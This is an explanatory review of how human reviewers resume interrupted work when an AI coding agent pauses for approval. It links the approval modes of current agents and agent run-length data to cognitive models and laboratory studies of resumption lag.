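# Resumption lag when human reviewers return to an interrupted AI agent task

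## What does a reviewer do on returning to an agent's task?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model uses tools to act, such as by reading and editing files, running commands and calling other software, often over many steps. Most commercial agents can pause at checkpoints and wait for a person to approve, reject or correct the next step. By the time an agent reaches a checkpoint, the reviewer has often turned to other work and must return to a task that has progressed in the meantime. Psychologists study similar returns by measuring resumption lag, the time from the end of an interruption to the person's first action on the original task. This measure comes from experiments on people who returned to their own half-finished work, and it captures only part of what a reviewer does.

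Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to move a web application's login records into a new database table. The agent starts reading files, and the developer turns to a colleague's bug report. Twenty minutes later, the developer gets a notification. The agent has stopped before running a command that would delete the old table, and it will not continue until the developer responds.

The login change is the primary task, meaning the one a person leaves and later resumes. The bug report is the interrupting task, which fills the time in between, and the interruption is all the time the developer spends on it. The labels don't rank the tasks by importance, and Trafton, Altmann and colleagues (2003), in *Preparing to resume an interrupted task*, don't assume that either one matters more. The gap is the time between the reviewer leaving the agent's task and returning to it, which in this case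 is 20 minutes plus however long the notification waits.

The notification also interrupts the developer's work on the bug report. The short time between the warning of an interruption and its start is called the interruption lag, and a person can use it to prepare to resume. The developer might finish a sentence of the bug report or leave the cursor on the suspect line before switching. When the developer left the agent's task earlier, there was no alert because they chose the moment, but they could have left a note then too.

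### The stages of a return

The return begins when the developer notices the request. A sound or banner draws attention quickly, but a terminal window hidden behind others may go unseen for an hour. The developer then has to leave the bug report, and few people stop mid-thought. Trafton and colleagues cite office research in which people strongly tended to reach a logical stopping point before attending to an interruption.

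The reviewer then has to find the session, which is trivial with one agent but harder with six. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, has had a screen for this since May 2026. Anthropic's *Week 20 · May 11–15, 2026* (2026) describes a single list of all sessions that shows which are running, which are blocked on the user's input and which are done. Such a list helps the reviewer notice that a session needs attention and find it, but it helps little with the next stage.

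In that stage, the reviewer rebuilds context. Rebuild time is the time they spend recovering the goal, the agent's progress and the meaning of the request before judging it. The developer must recall why the login records are being moved and whether existing users have to stay logged in. They must learn whether the agent has copied the old records across and whether the tests passed. They must also work out what the command would do, especially whether it would act on a test database or the live one. The developer can remember the goal, though less readily after working on something else, but they can't remember the agent's progress because they weren't there to see it.

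The developer then judges whether it is right to delete the table now. In practice, this stage overlaps with the previous one, since the line in the agent's log that names the database may also be enough to decide. The developer answers with a key press, or types a few sentences to correct the agent. Finally, the developer returns to the bug report and goes through a second resumption lag while picking up that task again.

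Two measures recur in research on such returns, and they cover different parts of the sequence. Resumption lag starts when the developer leaves the other work. Decision time runs from seeing an approval request to answering it, so it includes both the time spent rebuilding context and the time spent judging the request.

| Stage | In the example | Within resumption lag? | Within decision time? |
|---|---|---|---|
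| Noticing the request | The notification appears and the developer sees it | No | No |
| Leaving the other work | Finishing a thought in the bug report | No | No |
| Finding the session | Opening the right window | Yes | No |
| Rebuilding context | Recalling the goal, reading what the agent did | Yes, up to the first action | Yes |
| Judging | Deciding whether to delete the table | Only if no action comes earlier | Yes |
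| Answering | Approving, rejecting or correcting | Only if it is the first action | Yes, and it ends here |
| Going back to the other work | Picking up the bug report | No; a second lag begins | No |

### What a short lag can hide

The experiment by Trafton and colleagues shows how narrow the classic measure of resumption lag is. They had 17 employees of the US Naval Research Laboratory plan tank missions on a computer. The software interrupted each session ten times, replacing the planning screen with a different task for about 30 seconds and then restoring it. The researchers measured the lag from the return of the planning screen to the participant's first mouse click or key press. Because the software switched the screens, participants did not have to notice that it was time to return, leave the other task or find the planning screen, so almost all of the lag was thinking time.

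In a planning task, the first click after an interruption is usually a step in the plan, and choosing a sensible step requires some idea of what the plan was. A developer can click "approve" in an approval dialog without any such idea. A developer who does so two seconds after opening the session has a resumption lag of two seconds, but may not have recalled anything about the task. A more careful developer who starts scrolling back through the agent's log after two seconds, then reads for ten minutes, has the same resumption lag. Resumption lag therefore can't be used to distinguish a careful review from a careless one.

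Decision time does separate these two cases, but a long one may mean that the developer read closely or that they took a phone call with the request open. A program can easily log when it displayed a request and when the answer arrived, but those times don't show when anyone looked at the screen. A decision time calculated from them may therefore include the first three stages of the return, which have nothing to do with how hard the request was to understand.

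Any action takes some time to plan, even without an interruption, so Trafton and colleagues subtracted each participant's average time between actions from the average resumption lag and called the difference a disruption score. This correction carries over well to reviewers, for whom the baseline would be the time the same person needs for a similar request after watching the agent all along. Decision time minus that baseline would be approximately the time added by having been away.

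### How current agents request approval

Whether the developer gets 20 undisturbed minutes depends on the agent's settings. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 production agent systems as of April 2026. Fifteen let users approve individual operations during a run, and 16 let users set boundaries on what the agent could reach. Many systems combine the two.

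The strictest arrangement requires the reviewer to approve each action. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's Manual mode stops the agent before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. The example could hardly occur in this mode, because the agent would have prompted the developer to return at the first file edit. Wang and colleagues write that a single request to restructure a login module can trigger dozens of prompts, and the developer then switches back and forth between the agent's actions and their own work.

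Other settings move approval to the start and let it cover more of the session. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent investigates and proposes a plan, which the user approves before any edits begin. The user can then allow edits without further prompts or keep checking each one. A separate setting accepts file edits inside the project folder from the start, and the user inspects the changes afterwards.

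A third arrangement ties approval to a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and networks the agent can access. OpenAI offers a policy that lets its coding agent, Codex, work freely inside the sandbox and stop for approval only when it needs to go outside. In the standard sandbox for local work, Codex can read files, edit within the project and run routine commands, according to OpenAI's documentation. The login example fits this arrangement best, because the agent spends 20 minutes editing and testing inside the sandbox and then asks to act on a database outside it.

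Some teams review an agent's work only at the end. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes engineers at Adobe and the self-driving company Nuro who receive finished pull requests (proposed code changes awaiting review). At Nuro, the agents work overnight, and a reviewer returns once to review everything the agent did.

The same announcement describes auto mode, in which a second model, rather than the user, checks each proposed action and blocks those it classes as risky. The user sees a request mainly when the agent cannot find another way forward. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program returns to manual approval. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its subscription plans in August 2026, and according to its current documentation, it is now also the default for terminal and editor sessions on every plan.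 OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a comparable option for Codex, in which a reviewer agent handles eligible requests at the sandbox boundary. Before Anthropic's change, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already started in a mode that skips permission checks.

New Claude Code users therefore no longer start with per-action approval. The remaining checkpoints probably come after longer runs and involve harder questions, although Anthropic has not published figures on this. It does report that users approve 97% of permission prompts and reject 39% of plans. This difference suggests that users read plans more carefully than single commands, but it is hard to interpret because most permission prompts concern safe, routine commands.

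People also return for reasons other than permission requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify the reasons Claude Code stops on its own. The most common, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Approval or confirmation before an action accounted for 11%. A choice between two designs has no default button, so it is harder for the reviewer to answer without rebuilding some context.

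### How long agents run between human inputs

Anthropic measured the length of turns in Claude Code. A turn starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks the user a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

Later data from a different product look similar. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.5 million sessions of GitHub Copilot's coding agent from the first week of June 2026. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub. The median turn lasted 63 seconds, and nine in ten ended within 392 seconds. The mean was 396 seconds, above the 90th percentile, which implies that a small share of very long turns accounts for most of the time agents spend running.

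A developer can give input during a turn as well as between turns. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, reports around ten agent actions per user prompt, and sometimes over 100. A developer who approves each action could get several requests within one turn, so turn length overstates the time between that developer's inputs.

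The 20-minute example is therefore far longer than the typical run, though some developers do describe runs of that length. In the interviews behind *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), participants working on production software mostly delegated small tasks, which one said took a "few dozen seconds to a minute". Another reported runs of 20 to 25 minutes for prototypes, and an advanced user reported 15 to 20. Agents can run for longer when nobody stops them. *AgentTime* (2026) reports a mean of 85 minutes for Claude Opus 4.8 and 17.5 minutes for GPT-5.5 on a benchmark in which agents rebuild existing programs. The agents had no reviewer to wait for in these tests, so the times indicate what is possible more than what developers do.

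Run length is also only part of the gap, since an agent that has stopped may wait a long time for its user. Liu and colleagues' plot of user idle time between turns has a median of 25 minutes, while their table of idle computing resources has medians of roughly three to four minutes for pauses that span two turns. The plot appears to count sessions and the table individual pauses, which may explain the difference. Both include reading the agent's output, writing the next prompt, meetings, lunch and whole nights, so neither measures decision time.

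During a 20-minute gap, the agent may have worked the whole time, or it may have worked for one minute and waited for 19. The developer has had the same time to forget the goal in both cases, but has far more to catch up on after the longer run. Reporting only the length of the gap would hide this difference.

The time a developer loses to returns over a working day depends on how long it takes to rebuild context each time, measured separately from noticing the request and judging it. It also depends on the number of checkpoints and the work done between them. Multiplying the time for one return by the number of checkpoints could overestimate or underestimate the total, because closer checkpoints shorten each gap and leave less to read, while demanding work in between may make each return slower.

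## Why does picking up a suspended task take time?

A prominent explanation of resumption lag treats the goal of an unfinished task as an ordinary memory, which fades while a person works on something else and then takes time to retrieve. Altmann and Trafton (2002) turned this idea into a mathematical model in *Memory for goals*. Other researchers attribute the time to restoring intermediate results, finding one's place on the screen, or working out the task's state again from what the screen shows.

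### Goals as ordinary memories

Earlier theories gave little reason to expect a lag. Many represented goals as a stack, a list with the newest goal on top, where finishing that goal exposes the one beneath. ACT-R, a theory of human cognition that researchers run as a computer program, included such a stack. *Interrupting Problem Solving* notes that a suspended goal in ACT-R stayed active without rehearsal, so a person could always retrieve it instantly and without error. Altmann and Trafton argue that researchers first used the stack as a convenience for studying the order of people's steps, and that psychologists later mistook it for a fact about memory. Altmann and Trafton switched off the stack and let goals follow the same rules as ACT-R's other memories.

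Those rules are based on activation, which is how readily a person can retrieve a memory. When someone wonders what they were doing, the most active goal comes to mind and directs what they do next. Activation fluctuates randomly, so sometimes a different goal comes to mind than the one that is most active on average. Altmann and Trafton derive three constraints from this.

The first is the interference level. Old goals decay gradually, and what remains of them competes with the current goal. Altmann and Trafton define the interference level as the expected activation of the strongest competitor. Only a goal above that level is more likely to come to mind than all of its competitors. For the developer in the login example, the goal of moving the records competes with the bug report and with whatever else they did that morning.

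Under the strengthening constraint, a new goal has to be stronger than this clutter before it can direct behaviour. A person strengthens it by bringing it to mind repeatedly, about once every 100 milliseconds in Altmann and Trafton's simulation, so setting a goal takes time. But a goal that is strengthened too much becomes strong clutter once the person has moved on. For a puzzle in which a new goal came up about every seven seconds, Altmann and Trafton calculated that half a second of strengthening was too little to keep the goal in mind until the next one arrived, three seconds left too much clutter, and one to two seconds was about right.

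The priming constraint matters most for resumption. Newer goals become more active in memory than a suspended one, and apart from a chance fluctuation, only a retrieval cue can make the suspended goal the most active again. The cue has to be present when the person returns, and the person must have linked it to the goal before leaving by attending to both at roughly the same time. A cue works best when it is linked to few other goals. If the developer looked at the name of the old login table while planning the change, seeing that name later can bring the plan back to mind. A notification sound that the developer hears for every session is a poor cue because it is linked to all of them.

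A cue can also be a thought. Altmann and Trafton use this to explain why people leave their originals in the photocopier. While someone is making copies, the goal of making them acts as a cue for each step. Once the copies are done, that cue is gone, and the person can easily forget the last step, which is to take back the original.

The interruption lag matters in the model because cues must be linked in advance, and the lag is the last chance to link them. Trafton has since extended the model to prospective memory, which is remembering to do something later. Trafton and Harrison (2023), in *A memory for goals model of prospective memory*, fitted the extended version to data from a classic experimental design.

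### From activation to retrieval time

Altmann and Trafton calculate a goal's activation from its history:

*m* = ln(*n* / √*T*)

Here *m* is activation, *n* is the number of times the person has brought the goal to mind, and *T* is the time since they first formed it. While the person only rehearses the goal, *n* grows quickly and activation rises. When they turn to the work itself, *n* almost stops growing but *T* keeps increasing, so activation falls.

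The formula also shows why extra strengthening backfires. Doubling the time spent strengthening a goal doubles both *n* and *T* at the end of that time, which raises the goal's peak activation by ln √2, or about 0.35. If the person also doubled the strengthening time for all their earlier goals, those goals have twice the *n* at the same age, and the interference level rises by ln 2, or about 0.69, so the new goal stands out less even though it is stronger than before.

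A second rule turns activation into time. Altmann and Trafton (2007), in *Timecourse of recovery from task interruption*, take it from ACT-R:

*RT* = *F* · e^(−*A*)

*RT* is response time, *A* is activation, and *F* is a scale factor that also absorbs the time for everything other than retrieval, such as moving the mouse. In the 2007 paper, *A* covers only the priming from cues. In ACT-R, total activation is the sum of this priming and the history-based activation *m*. Without any priming, *A* equals *m*, and the two rules combine into a simple one:

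*RT* = *F* · √*T* / *n*

Suppose the developer brought the login goal to mind ten times while writing the request, then left. Retrieving the goal after 20 minutes takes twice as long as after five, because the goal is four times as old and retrieval time grows with the square root of its age. If the developer had brought it to mind 20 times, retrieving it after 20 minutes would take half as long, the same as after five minutes with ten rehearsals. A cue that adds 0.5 units of priming would cut the time by a further 39%, since e^(−0.5) is about 0.61.

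*T* is the age of the goal, which is close to the length of the gap only if the developer left soon after setting it. The formula also simplifies ACT-R's full equation, which adds up a separate, fading contribution from each time the person brought the goal to mind. Altmann and Trafton assumed that those times were evenly spaced. If they all came in one burst just before the developer left, the full equation still gives the same doubling. But if the developer worked on the task steadily for an hour before leaving it for 20 minutes, retrieval time increases by about 15% under the short formula and about 70% under the full equation. The simple rule therefore suits a developer who delegates and leaves better than one who stops in the middle of their own work.

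ACT-R limits how long retrieval can take. If a memory's activation is below the retrieval threshold, the search for it fails, and the person can try again or do something else, such as planning afresh. The model therefore predicts that after a long gap, people will fail to retrieve a goal more often and take longer when they succeed. In the puzzle that Altmann and Trafton modelled, goals were suspended for only seconds, so it doesn't show whether a goal would fall below the threshold after 20 minutes.

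Retrieving one goal is also too quick to account for much of the lag. If it takes half a second, quadrupling the gap adds only another half second. In their 2007 paper, Altmann and Trafton therefore assume that a complex task has many connected elements, including subgoals, plans and earlier results that still matter. After an interruption, a person retrieves these one by one, and each makes the next easier to retrieve. With a link strength of 0.5 between neighbours, the second element receives 0.5 units of priming and the third 0.75. Their response times are then 61% and 47% of the first element's, and later ones approach 37%. Altmann and Trafton fitted this version to an experiment in which people took around ten actions, or about 15 seconds, to return to full speed. Resumption lag ends at the first of those actions, so it doesn't include the rest of the recovery.

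### How well the model fits

Altmann and Trafton tested the original model on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Before moving a large disk, the player has to clear the smaller ones out of its way, and suspends the goal for the large disk in the meantime. The disks work as cues because the player looks at a disk when deciding where it should go and sees it again when a later move uncovers it.

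A simulation based on the model accounted for 99% of the variation in the time between moves on four-disk puzzles and 95% on five-disk puzzles. An older simulation with a goal stack fitted the times equally well, so timing alone gives no reason to prefer either one. But the older simulation made no errors, because a stack never loses a goal. It solved every puzzle in the fewest possible moves, 15 for four disks and 31 for five. Altmann and Trafton set their model's parameters using the timing data, then predicted that people would need 17.7 moves for four disks and 50.6 for five. The players averaged 19.2 and 53.5.

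This is good evidence that people forget goals the way the model describes, at least over a few seconds and within a single task. The puzzle had no interruptions, though, and the players made every move themselves.

### Losing intermediate results

Salvucci, Taatgen and Borst began *Toward a Unified Theory of the Multitasking Continuum* (2009) with a contradiction between threaded cognition, the theory they worked with, and the memory-for-goals model. Threaded cognition is a theory of how people do several things at once, such as talking while driving. Its goals can be active side by side and don't decay, whereas goals in the memory-for-goals model compete and fade.

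They solved this by splitting the goal in two. One part keeps track of which task the person is doing, and several of these can run in parallel. The other part, the problem state, contains the working information for the task, such as a half-solved equation. A person can hold the problem state of only one task at a time. When they switch to another task that needs one, the old problem state goes into memory, where it fades like other memories. When they return, they have to retrieve and restore it, which takes time and sometimes fails. They can protect it by rehearsing it during the interruption, but this slows the other work.

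Borst, Taatgen and van Rijn later applied this problem-state bottleneck to interruptions in *What Makes Interruptions Disruptive?* (2015). Their model complements the memory-for-goals model more than it competes with it, because in both models the same kind of memory stores what the person puts aside. It also predicts which kinds of work make an interruption disruptive. A developer who is tracing a bug with three variable values in mind will lose those values on opening an approval request that needs thought, while a developer who is closing duplicate bug reports has almost nothing to lose.

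In a puzzle similar to the Tower of Hanoi, Hodgetts and Jones found that people retrieved their goals more slowly after a more complex interruption. The bottleneck would explain this if only the complex interruption needed a problem state. The memory-for-goals model can also explain it, because a complex interruption leaves less opportunity to rehearse the goals.

### Finding the place again

People who return to a screen also have to find where they were, and Altmann and Trafton's equations have no term for that. In *Now, where was I?*, Ratwani and Trafton (2006) compared three ways people might do this: retracing the task from the beginning, using something visible as a cue, or remembering the approximate location. Eleven students read down a column of 22 numbers and copied the odd ones into a second column. Instant messages with an addition problem interrupted them for about ten seconds,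 once early in the column and once late.

An eye tracker recorded where the students looked after an interruption. When interrupted early, at around the sixth number, they returned to about the sixth, and when interrupted late, at around the 15th, they returned to about the 11th. They remembered the general area rather than starting again from the top, but they remembered it less precisely when they were further into the task.

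In a second study, reported in *Spatial memory guides task resumption*, Ratwani and Trafton (2008) tried to disrupt this memory. They used a similar copying task and interrupted 36 students for 15 seconds at a time. Half did sums during the interruption, and the other half compared rotated letters and digits, which occupies spatial memory. The average resumption lag was 4.0 seconds after the sums and 4.5 seconds after the rotations. After the rotations, students' eyes also returned further from where they had left off, an average of 3.5 cells away compared with 2.6 after the sums. The rotation problems don't seem to have been harder, since students solved more of them than sums, with about the same accuracy.

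Half a second is a small effect, but both groups were interrupted for the same length of time, so decay alone can't explain it. Ratwani and Trafton suggest adding a first step to the memory-for-goals model, in which spatial memory guides the eyes to the right cue, which then brings back the goal. The copying task had only one goal throughout, and the students needed to remember little more than their place in the column. For a developer returning to a long plan, finding the place would be a smaller part of resuming the task.

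### Working it out again from the display

A person may also resume a task without recalling much. *On Reconstruction of Task Context after Interruption* (2010) argues that theories had treated resumption almost entirely as a matter of memory, but that in many tasks people rebuild the context by looking again at the information they need.

Altmann and Trafton's simulation suggests that reconstructing a goal takes much longer than remembering it when there is a lot to work out. They disabled the simulation's ability to retrieve goals, so whenever no simple rule settled the next move, it had to plan again from the position of the disks. This made little difference on four-disk puzzles, where only one move was noticeably too slow. On five-disk puzzles, the simulation took much longer than people did on at least four moves, and the share of variation it accounted for fell from 95% to 52%.

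Altmann and Trafton expected people to plan from the visible state of a task more often as goals become more complex and cues less obvious, because recall gets harder. They note that planning from scratch is common in problems without a clear structure. Software development often fits that description.

### Where the predictions differ

The table compares the four accounts. Some entries extend an account to cases its published version doesn't address, especially for reconstruction, which appears here in its pure form, without any recall.

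| Account | What takes the time | Effect of a longer gap | Interrupting task that does most harm | What helps on the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for goals | Retrieving the goal and related elements | Slower or failed retrieval | One that prevents rehearsal | A cue the person linked to the goal before leaving |
| Problem-state bottleneck | Restoring intermediate results | Slower or failed retrieval | One with intermediate results of its own | The intermediate results themselves |
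| Spatial memory | Finding the place | Probably less precise | A spatial one | An unchanged layout |
| Reconstruction | Reading and working out the state | None in itself | None in particular | All the information needed, seen before or not |

The accounts disagree most clearly about information the person first sees on returning, such as a summary the agent wrote during the gap. A pure reconstruction account predicts that a good summary helps as much as anything the person had seen before. In the memory-for-goals model, new text can remind the person of the goal only if it contains something they had already linked to that goal.

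*Task Interruption* (Altmann and Trafton, 2004) provides some evidence that people don't resume a task only by reconstructing it from the display. The experiment either left the task visible or blanked the screen during the warning before an interruption, then restored the same display for everyone afterwards. If people relied only on that display, the blank screen shouldn't have mattered. With an eight-second warning, those who had seen the task resumed faster, which points to memory. The evidence is fairly weak because the effect wasn't reliable with shorter warnings and seemed to come from slower returns after a blank screen instead of faster returns after a visible one.

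### What the accounts predict for a reviewer

The developer who delegated the login change set the goal but carried out none of the steps. The points below are inferred from the four accounts, none of which was developed for this situation.

In the memory-for-goals model, the developer's goal fades like any other. Writing the request gave them several chances to rehearse it. Showing their own words beside the approval dialog should help them recall it, because they attended to those words while the goal was in mind. They are more likely to forget requirements that they thought of only briefly and never wrote down, such as keeping existing users logged in.

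The developer has never brought the agent's steps to mind, so *n* is zero and the formula gives no value, because zero has no logarithm. No cue can help the developer recall the steps, and the model doesn't cover how long it takes to read about them. A developer who approved a plan at the start has weak memories of the intended steps, and log entries that use the plan's wording could serve as cues.

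Even these memories may be weaker than those of someone who expects to do the work. In experiments that Altmann and Trafton discuss, people remembered actions better when they were about to perform them than when they were about to watch someone else do so. Altmann and Trafton suggest that people about to perform the actions had more reason to rehearse them, because they would have to recall each step rather than just recognise it. A developer who hands the steps to an agent similarly has little reason to rehearse them.

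The problem-state bottleneck predicts a delay when the developer returns to the bug report. They left few intermediate results behind in the login task, so they have little to restore when they return to it. But to judge whether the agent can safely delete the table, they must build a new problem state from the log, which displaces whatever they had in mind about the bug report. Having to restore that lengthens the second resumption lag. A request to rerun the tests may need no problem state, so it should leave their thinking about the bug report intact.

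Spatial memory should help the developer least. They may remember where they stopped reading the log, but everything they need to know comes after that point. A fixed place for approval requests would make them quicker to find but no easier to understand. Spatial memory would be more useful in source files whose layout the developer already knows.

Reconstruction is closest to what a reviewer does with the agent's progress. It predicts that rebuild time depends on how much there is to read and how clearly the screen presents it, and hardly at all on how long the developer was away. But it doesn't cover the whole return. A Tower of Hanoi player can see the final goal from the start and work out the rest from the disks. The developer can't tell from a command to delete a table why they wanted the records moved or which users it must not affect, so they have to remember those things unless the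 screen shows them.

The two most likely reasons a reviewer takes time to resume a task are that their memory of the goal has faded and that they have to read about the agent's steps. These are hard to separate in ordinary use because an agent usually does more during a longer gap. An experiment could separate them by showing some reviewers the same log after either five or 20 minutes, and showing others either a short or a long log after the same gap. If reviewers take longer to resume after a longer gap even when the log is the same, they are forgetting something. If the time increases only with the length of the log, they are spending most of that time reading.

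## How long are resumption lags in laboratory experiments?

In most laboratory experiments, people make their first move one to seven seconds after an interruption ends, which is a quarter of a second to five seconds longer than they need for a similar move without an interruption. The task in these experiments does not change during the interruption, so participants have nothing new to read when they return. Their lags therefore indicate how long it takes to remember a task and find one's place in it, but not how long it takes to catch up on an agent's work.

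### Interruptions of up to a minute

*Very Brief Interruptions Result in Resumption Cost* (Monk, Boehm-Davis and Trafton, 2004) used the shortest interruptions. Twelve students programmed a simulated video recorder by clicking buttons to enter a show's start time, end time, day and channel, which were listed on a card beside the screen. Every five seconds, the software blanked the screen for a quarter of a second, one second or five seconds. Students normally took 0.71 seconds between clicks. They took 0.97 seconds to click again after a quarter-second or one-second interruption, and 1.12 seconds after a five-second interruption.

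Monk and colleagues found equal lags after interruptions of a quarter of a second and one second. They conclude that goals decay very quickly, but decay alone should have made the lag longer after one second. The equal lags fit better with a fixed delay from losing sight of the task, plus a smaller delay that grows with the length of the interruption.

*The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, 2008) describes three experiments that used the same video recorder with longer interruptions. In the first, 12 students programming the recorder were interrupted for 3, 8 or 13 seconds to follow a moving aeroplane symbol with the mouse. Their average lag was 1.55 seconds, and it rose by about 0.03 seconds for each extra second of interruption.

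The second experiment extended the gaps to 58 seconds and analysed 11 students. A logarithmic curve fitted the average lags almost perfectly:

*lag* = 1,032 + 189.4 · ln(*gap*)

The curve gives a lag of 1.24 seconds after a 3-second gap, 1.52 seconds after 13 seconds and 1.80 seconds after 58 seconds. Each doubling of the gap adds about 0.13 seconds to the lag. Monk and colleagues found that the lag begins to level off between 13 and 23 seconds, and they found no significant difference between 38 and 58 seconds. The curve never becomes flat, but it rises by only 0.08 seconds between 38 and 58 seconds, which would be hard to detect with 11 people.

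This supports the idea that forgetting is fastest at first, but the lag levels off sooner than the simple retrieval rule in the previous section predicts. Under that rule, retrieval time grows with the square root of the goal's age, so the lag should rise at least twice as much between 13 and 58 seconds as between 3 and 13. In the fitted curve, both increases are about 0.28 seconds. This may be because students could rehearse their next step while following an aeroplane with the mouse.

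Errors were also more common after longer gaps. The first click broke the student's usual order for programming the recorder 2% of the time after a three-second gap and 10% of the time after 38 or 58 seconds. The researchers removed these clicks before calculating the lags, so the curve covers only returns where people remembered the next step.

The delay caused by an interruption also depends on the baseline. In the first experiment, students took 0.95 seconds between clicks on trials without interruptions, and compared with that, an interruption added 0.6 seconds. On trials with interruptions, they took only 0.51 seconds between their other clicks, which makes the added delay just over one second.

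The length of the interruption made a larger difference on a task that required more planning. In *Interruption of the Tower of London Task* (2006), Hodgetts and Jones asked 20 students to move five coloured disks between three pegs until they matched a target picture. The students planned each puzzle for at least eight seconds before starting. On some puzzles, the software interrupted them after the third move with either one mood checklist, which lasted 6 seconds, or three, which lasted 18 seconds in total. The next move took 4.9 seconds after the short interruption and 6.1 seconds after the long one, compared with 2.7 seconds without an interruption.

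Half the time, the software told students how long the interruption would be, and they could look at the frozen puzzle for as long as they liked before opening the checklist. They did not prepare for longer when they expected a longer interruption, averaging between 1.4 and 1.8 seconds in every condition.

Studies of interruptions lasting minutes have mixed results. Hodgetts and Jones cite an experiment by Gillie and Broadbent in which neither 30 seconds nor 2.75 minutes of simple sums disrupted a computer game about shopping, and one by Lahlou and colleagues in which two-minute interruptions disrupted text editing more than 30-second ones. Monk and colleagues argue that Gillie and Broadbent could easily have missed an effect because they compared performance over the whole period before and after the interruption, which can hide a difference of a second in the first action. They add that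 most of the decay may already have happened within the first 30 seconds.

### What people do while they are away

The third video recorder experiment compared three ways of spending the interruption. One group of 12 students looked at a blank screen, another followed the aeroplane, and a third listened to a letter every 1.6 seconds and judged whether it came before or after the previous one in the alphabet. The groups' average lags were 1.32, 1.61 and 1.79 seconds, respectively.

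Lag rose most with the length of the interruption in the group that judged letters, by 0.039 seconds for each extra second away, compared with 0.011 for the group with the blank screen. The letter group also chose a wrong first step on 6% of returns, compared with 2% or less in the other groups. Monk and colleagues explain this by rehearsal, since people can keep a goal in mind while looking at a blank screen but hardly at all while comparing letters.

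In the Tower of London task, the effect of the interrupting task was much larger. In one experiment, Hodgetts and Jones hid the target picture after the planning stage, so 27 students had to carry out their plan from memory. Each interruption lasted nine seconds. The next move took 2.0 seconds without an interruption, 2.8 after an empty break, 5.2 after a series of sums such as 2 + 3, and 6.8 after a single sum such as 27 + 38.

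Changing what people did during those nine seconds therefore added as much as four seconds to the lag, whereas tripling the length of the interruption in the mood checklist experiment added just over one second. Having any sums to do, even easy ones, accounted for more than half of the four seconds. The problem-state bottleneck can explain why the hard sum lengthened the lag more than the easy ones, because carrying a digit requires an intermediate result. It explains the effect of the easy sums less well, because most students would remember the answers. Lost rehearsal is a plausible reason for that effect, since the easy sums continued for the full nine seconds.

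Hodgetts and Jones are less convinced by the rehearsal explanation, because students could rehearse during the empty break and still took almost a second longer than usual. They suggest that a demanding task may instead draw on the same limited activation that keeps the suspended goal accessible.

Another of their experiments tested whether hard sums make it difficult to start any task afterwards. When 24 students did the sums between two puzzles, neither easy nor hard sums significantly slowed their planning of the next puzzle. The sums slowed them only in the middle of a puzzle, when they had unfinished moves to remember. Students also took longer to do the sums in the middle of a puzzle than between puzzles, so keeping the suspended task in mind slowed the interrupting task too.

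### Preparing to leave

In the experiments that measured the benefit of a warning, the warning never saved more time than participants spent waiting. Trafton and colleagues gave eight of their 17 participants an eight-second warning before each interruption of the tank game, and the others none. The software froze the mouse and keyboard during the warning, so participants could only look and think.

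Participants spoke their thoughts aloud, so the researchers could count how often they prepared to resume the task. Those who had a warning prepared before an average of 13.5 of their 30 interruptions. Those without one prepared for an average of 3.1, and had to do it while already working on the other task. Most preparation was about what to do next ("adjust the munitions") rather than what had just happened, and 79% of it referred to something visible on the screen.

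In the first of three 20-minute sessions, the warning shortened the lag by about four seconds. The advantage then disappeared because participants without a warning became faster at resuming, while those with one did not. By the third session, both groups still took slightly more than a second longer to resume than to perform an ordinary action. Trafton and colleagues suggest that practice can remove part of the lag, and that the rest may be a basic part of switching between tasks.

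Other experiments found less improvement with practice. In most of the Tower of London experiments, students returned no faster from later interruptions than from the first, though they were interrupted only six or eight times. In a much larger experiment, Altmann and Trafton (2007) tested 375 students on the tank game and found a modest improvement. In their fitted model, the time for the first action after an interruption fell from 4.3 seconds in the first 20 minutes to 3.8 seconds in the last 20.

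In the same experiment, lengthening the warning from 0.3 to 4.3 seconds shortened the resumption lag by about one second. For a third of the students, the game stayed active during the warning, and they benefited as much as the others. People may therefore benefit from a warning without losing working time if they can keep working during it. A developer who gets a notification while writing a bug report can do this as long as the request doesn't cover the screen or require an immediate answer.

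### Cues that change

Resumption lag also depends on how much of the screen the interruption covers. In *Contextual Cues Aid Recovery From Interruption* (2006), Hodgetts and Jones interrupted 21 students while they solved Tower of London puzzles. The interruption was a mood checklist that either covered the whole screen or appeared in one corner. Students took 6.7 seconds to make their next move after the full-screen checklist and 4.9 seconds after the one in the corner.

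The students in the corner condition could see the puzzle throughout the interruption, so they might have kept thinking about it. In a third condition, the puzzle froze for two seconds before the checklist covered the whole screen, and the next move took 4.8 seconds. Those two seconds helped as much as seeing the puzzle throughout, so thinking about it during the interruption can't be the only explanation.

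Hodgetts and Jones then changed the display while students were away. When they rearranged the colours of the disks but kept the solution the same, the next move took 5.7 seconds instead of 4.8. A second group took 6.6 seconds instead of 5.7. Changing the colour of the pegs was at least as noticeable but made no difference, because the solution does not depend on peg colour.

A final experiment with 38 students combined the pause and the colour change. Pausing for three seconds before the interruption shortened the lag only if the disks kept their colours. This is good evidence that people use the pause to link their next move to what they see, as the memory-for-goals model predicts. The result doesn't exclude reconstruction, though, because students who found the colours changed may have spent the extra time checking the new display against the target.

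People also prepare better when they expect to have to rely on memory. In *Improving the effectiveness of an interruption lag by inducing a memory-based strategy* (Morgan, Patrick and Tiley, 2013), participants copied a pattern that was easy, moderately hard or hard to look up. Given a five-second warning before the interruption, the group with the hardest pattern to look up resumed more of the interrupted trials and carried out more steps correctly from memory. An eye tracker showed that they spent more of the warning looking at the pattern.

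### Where in the task the interruption comes

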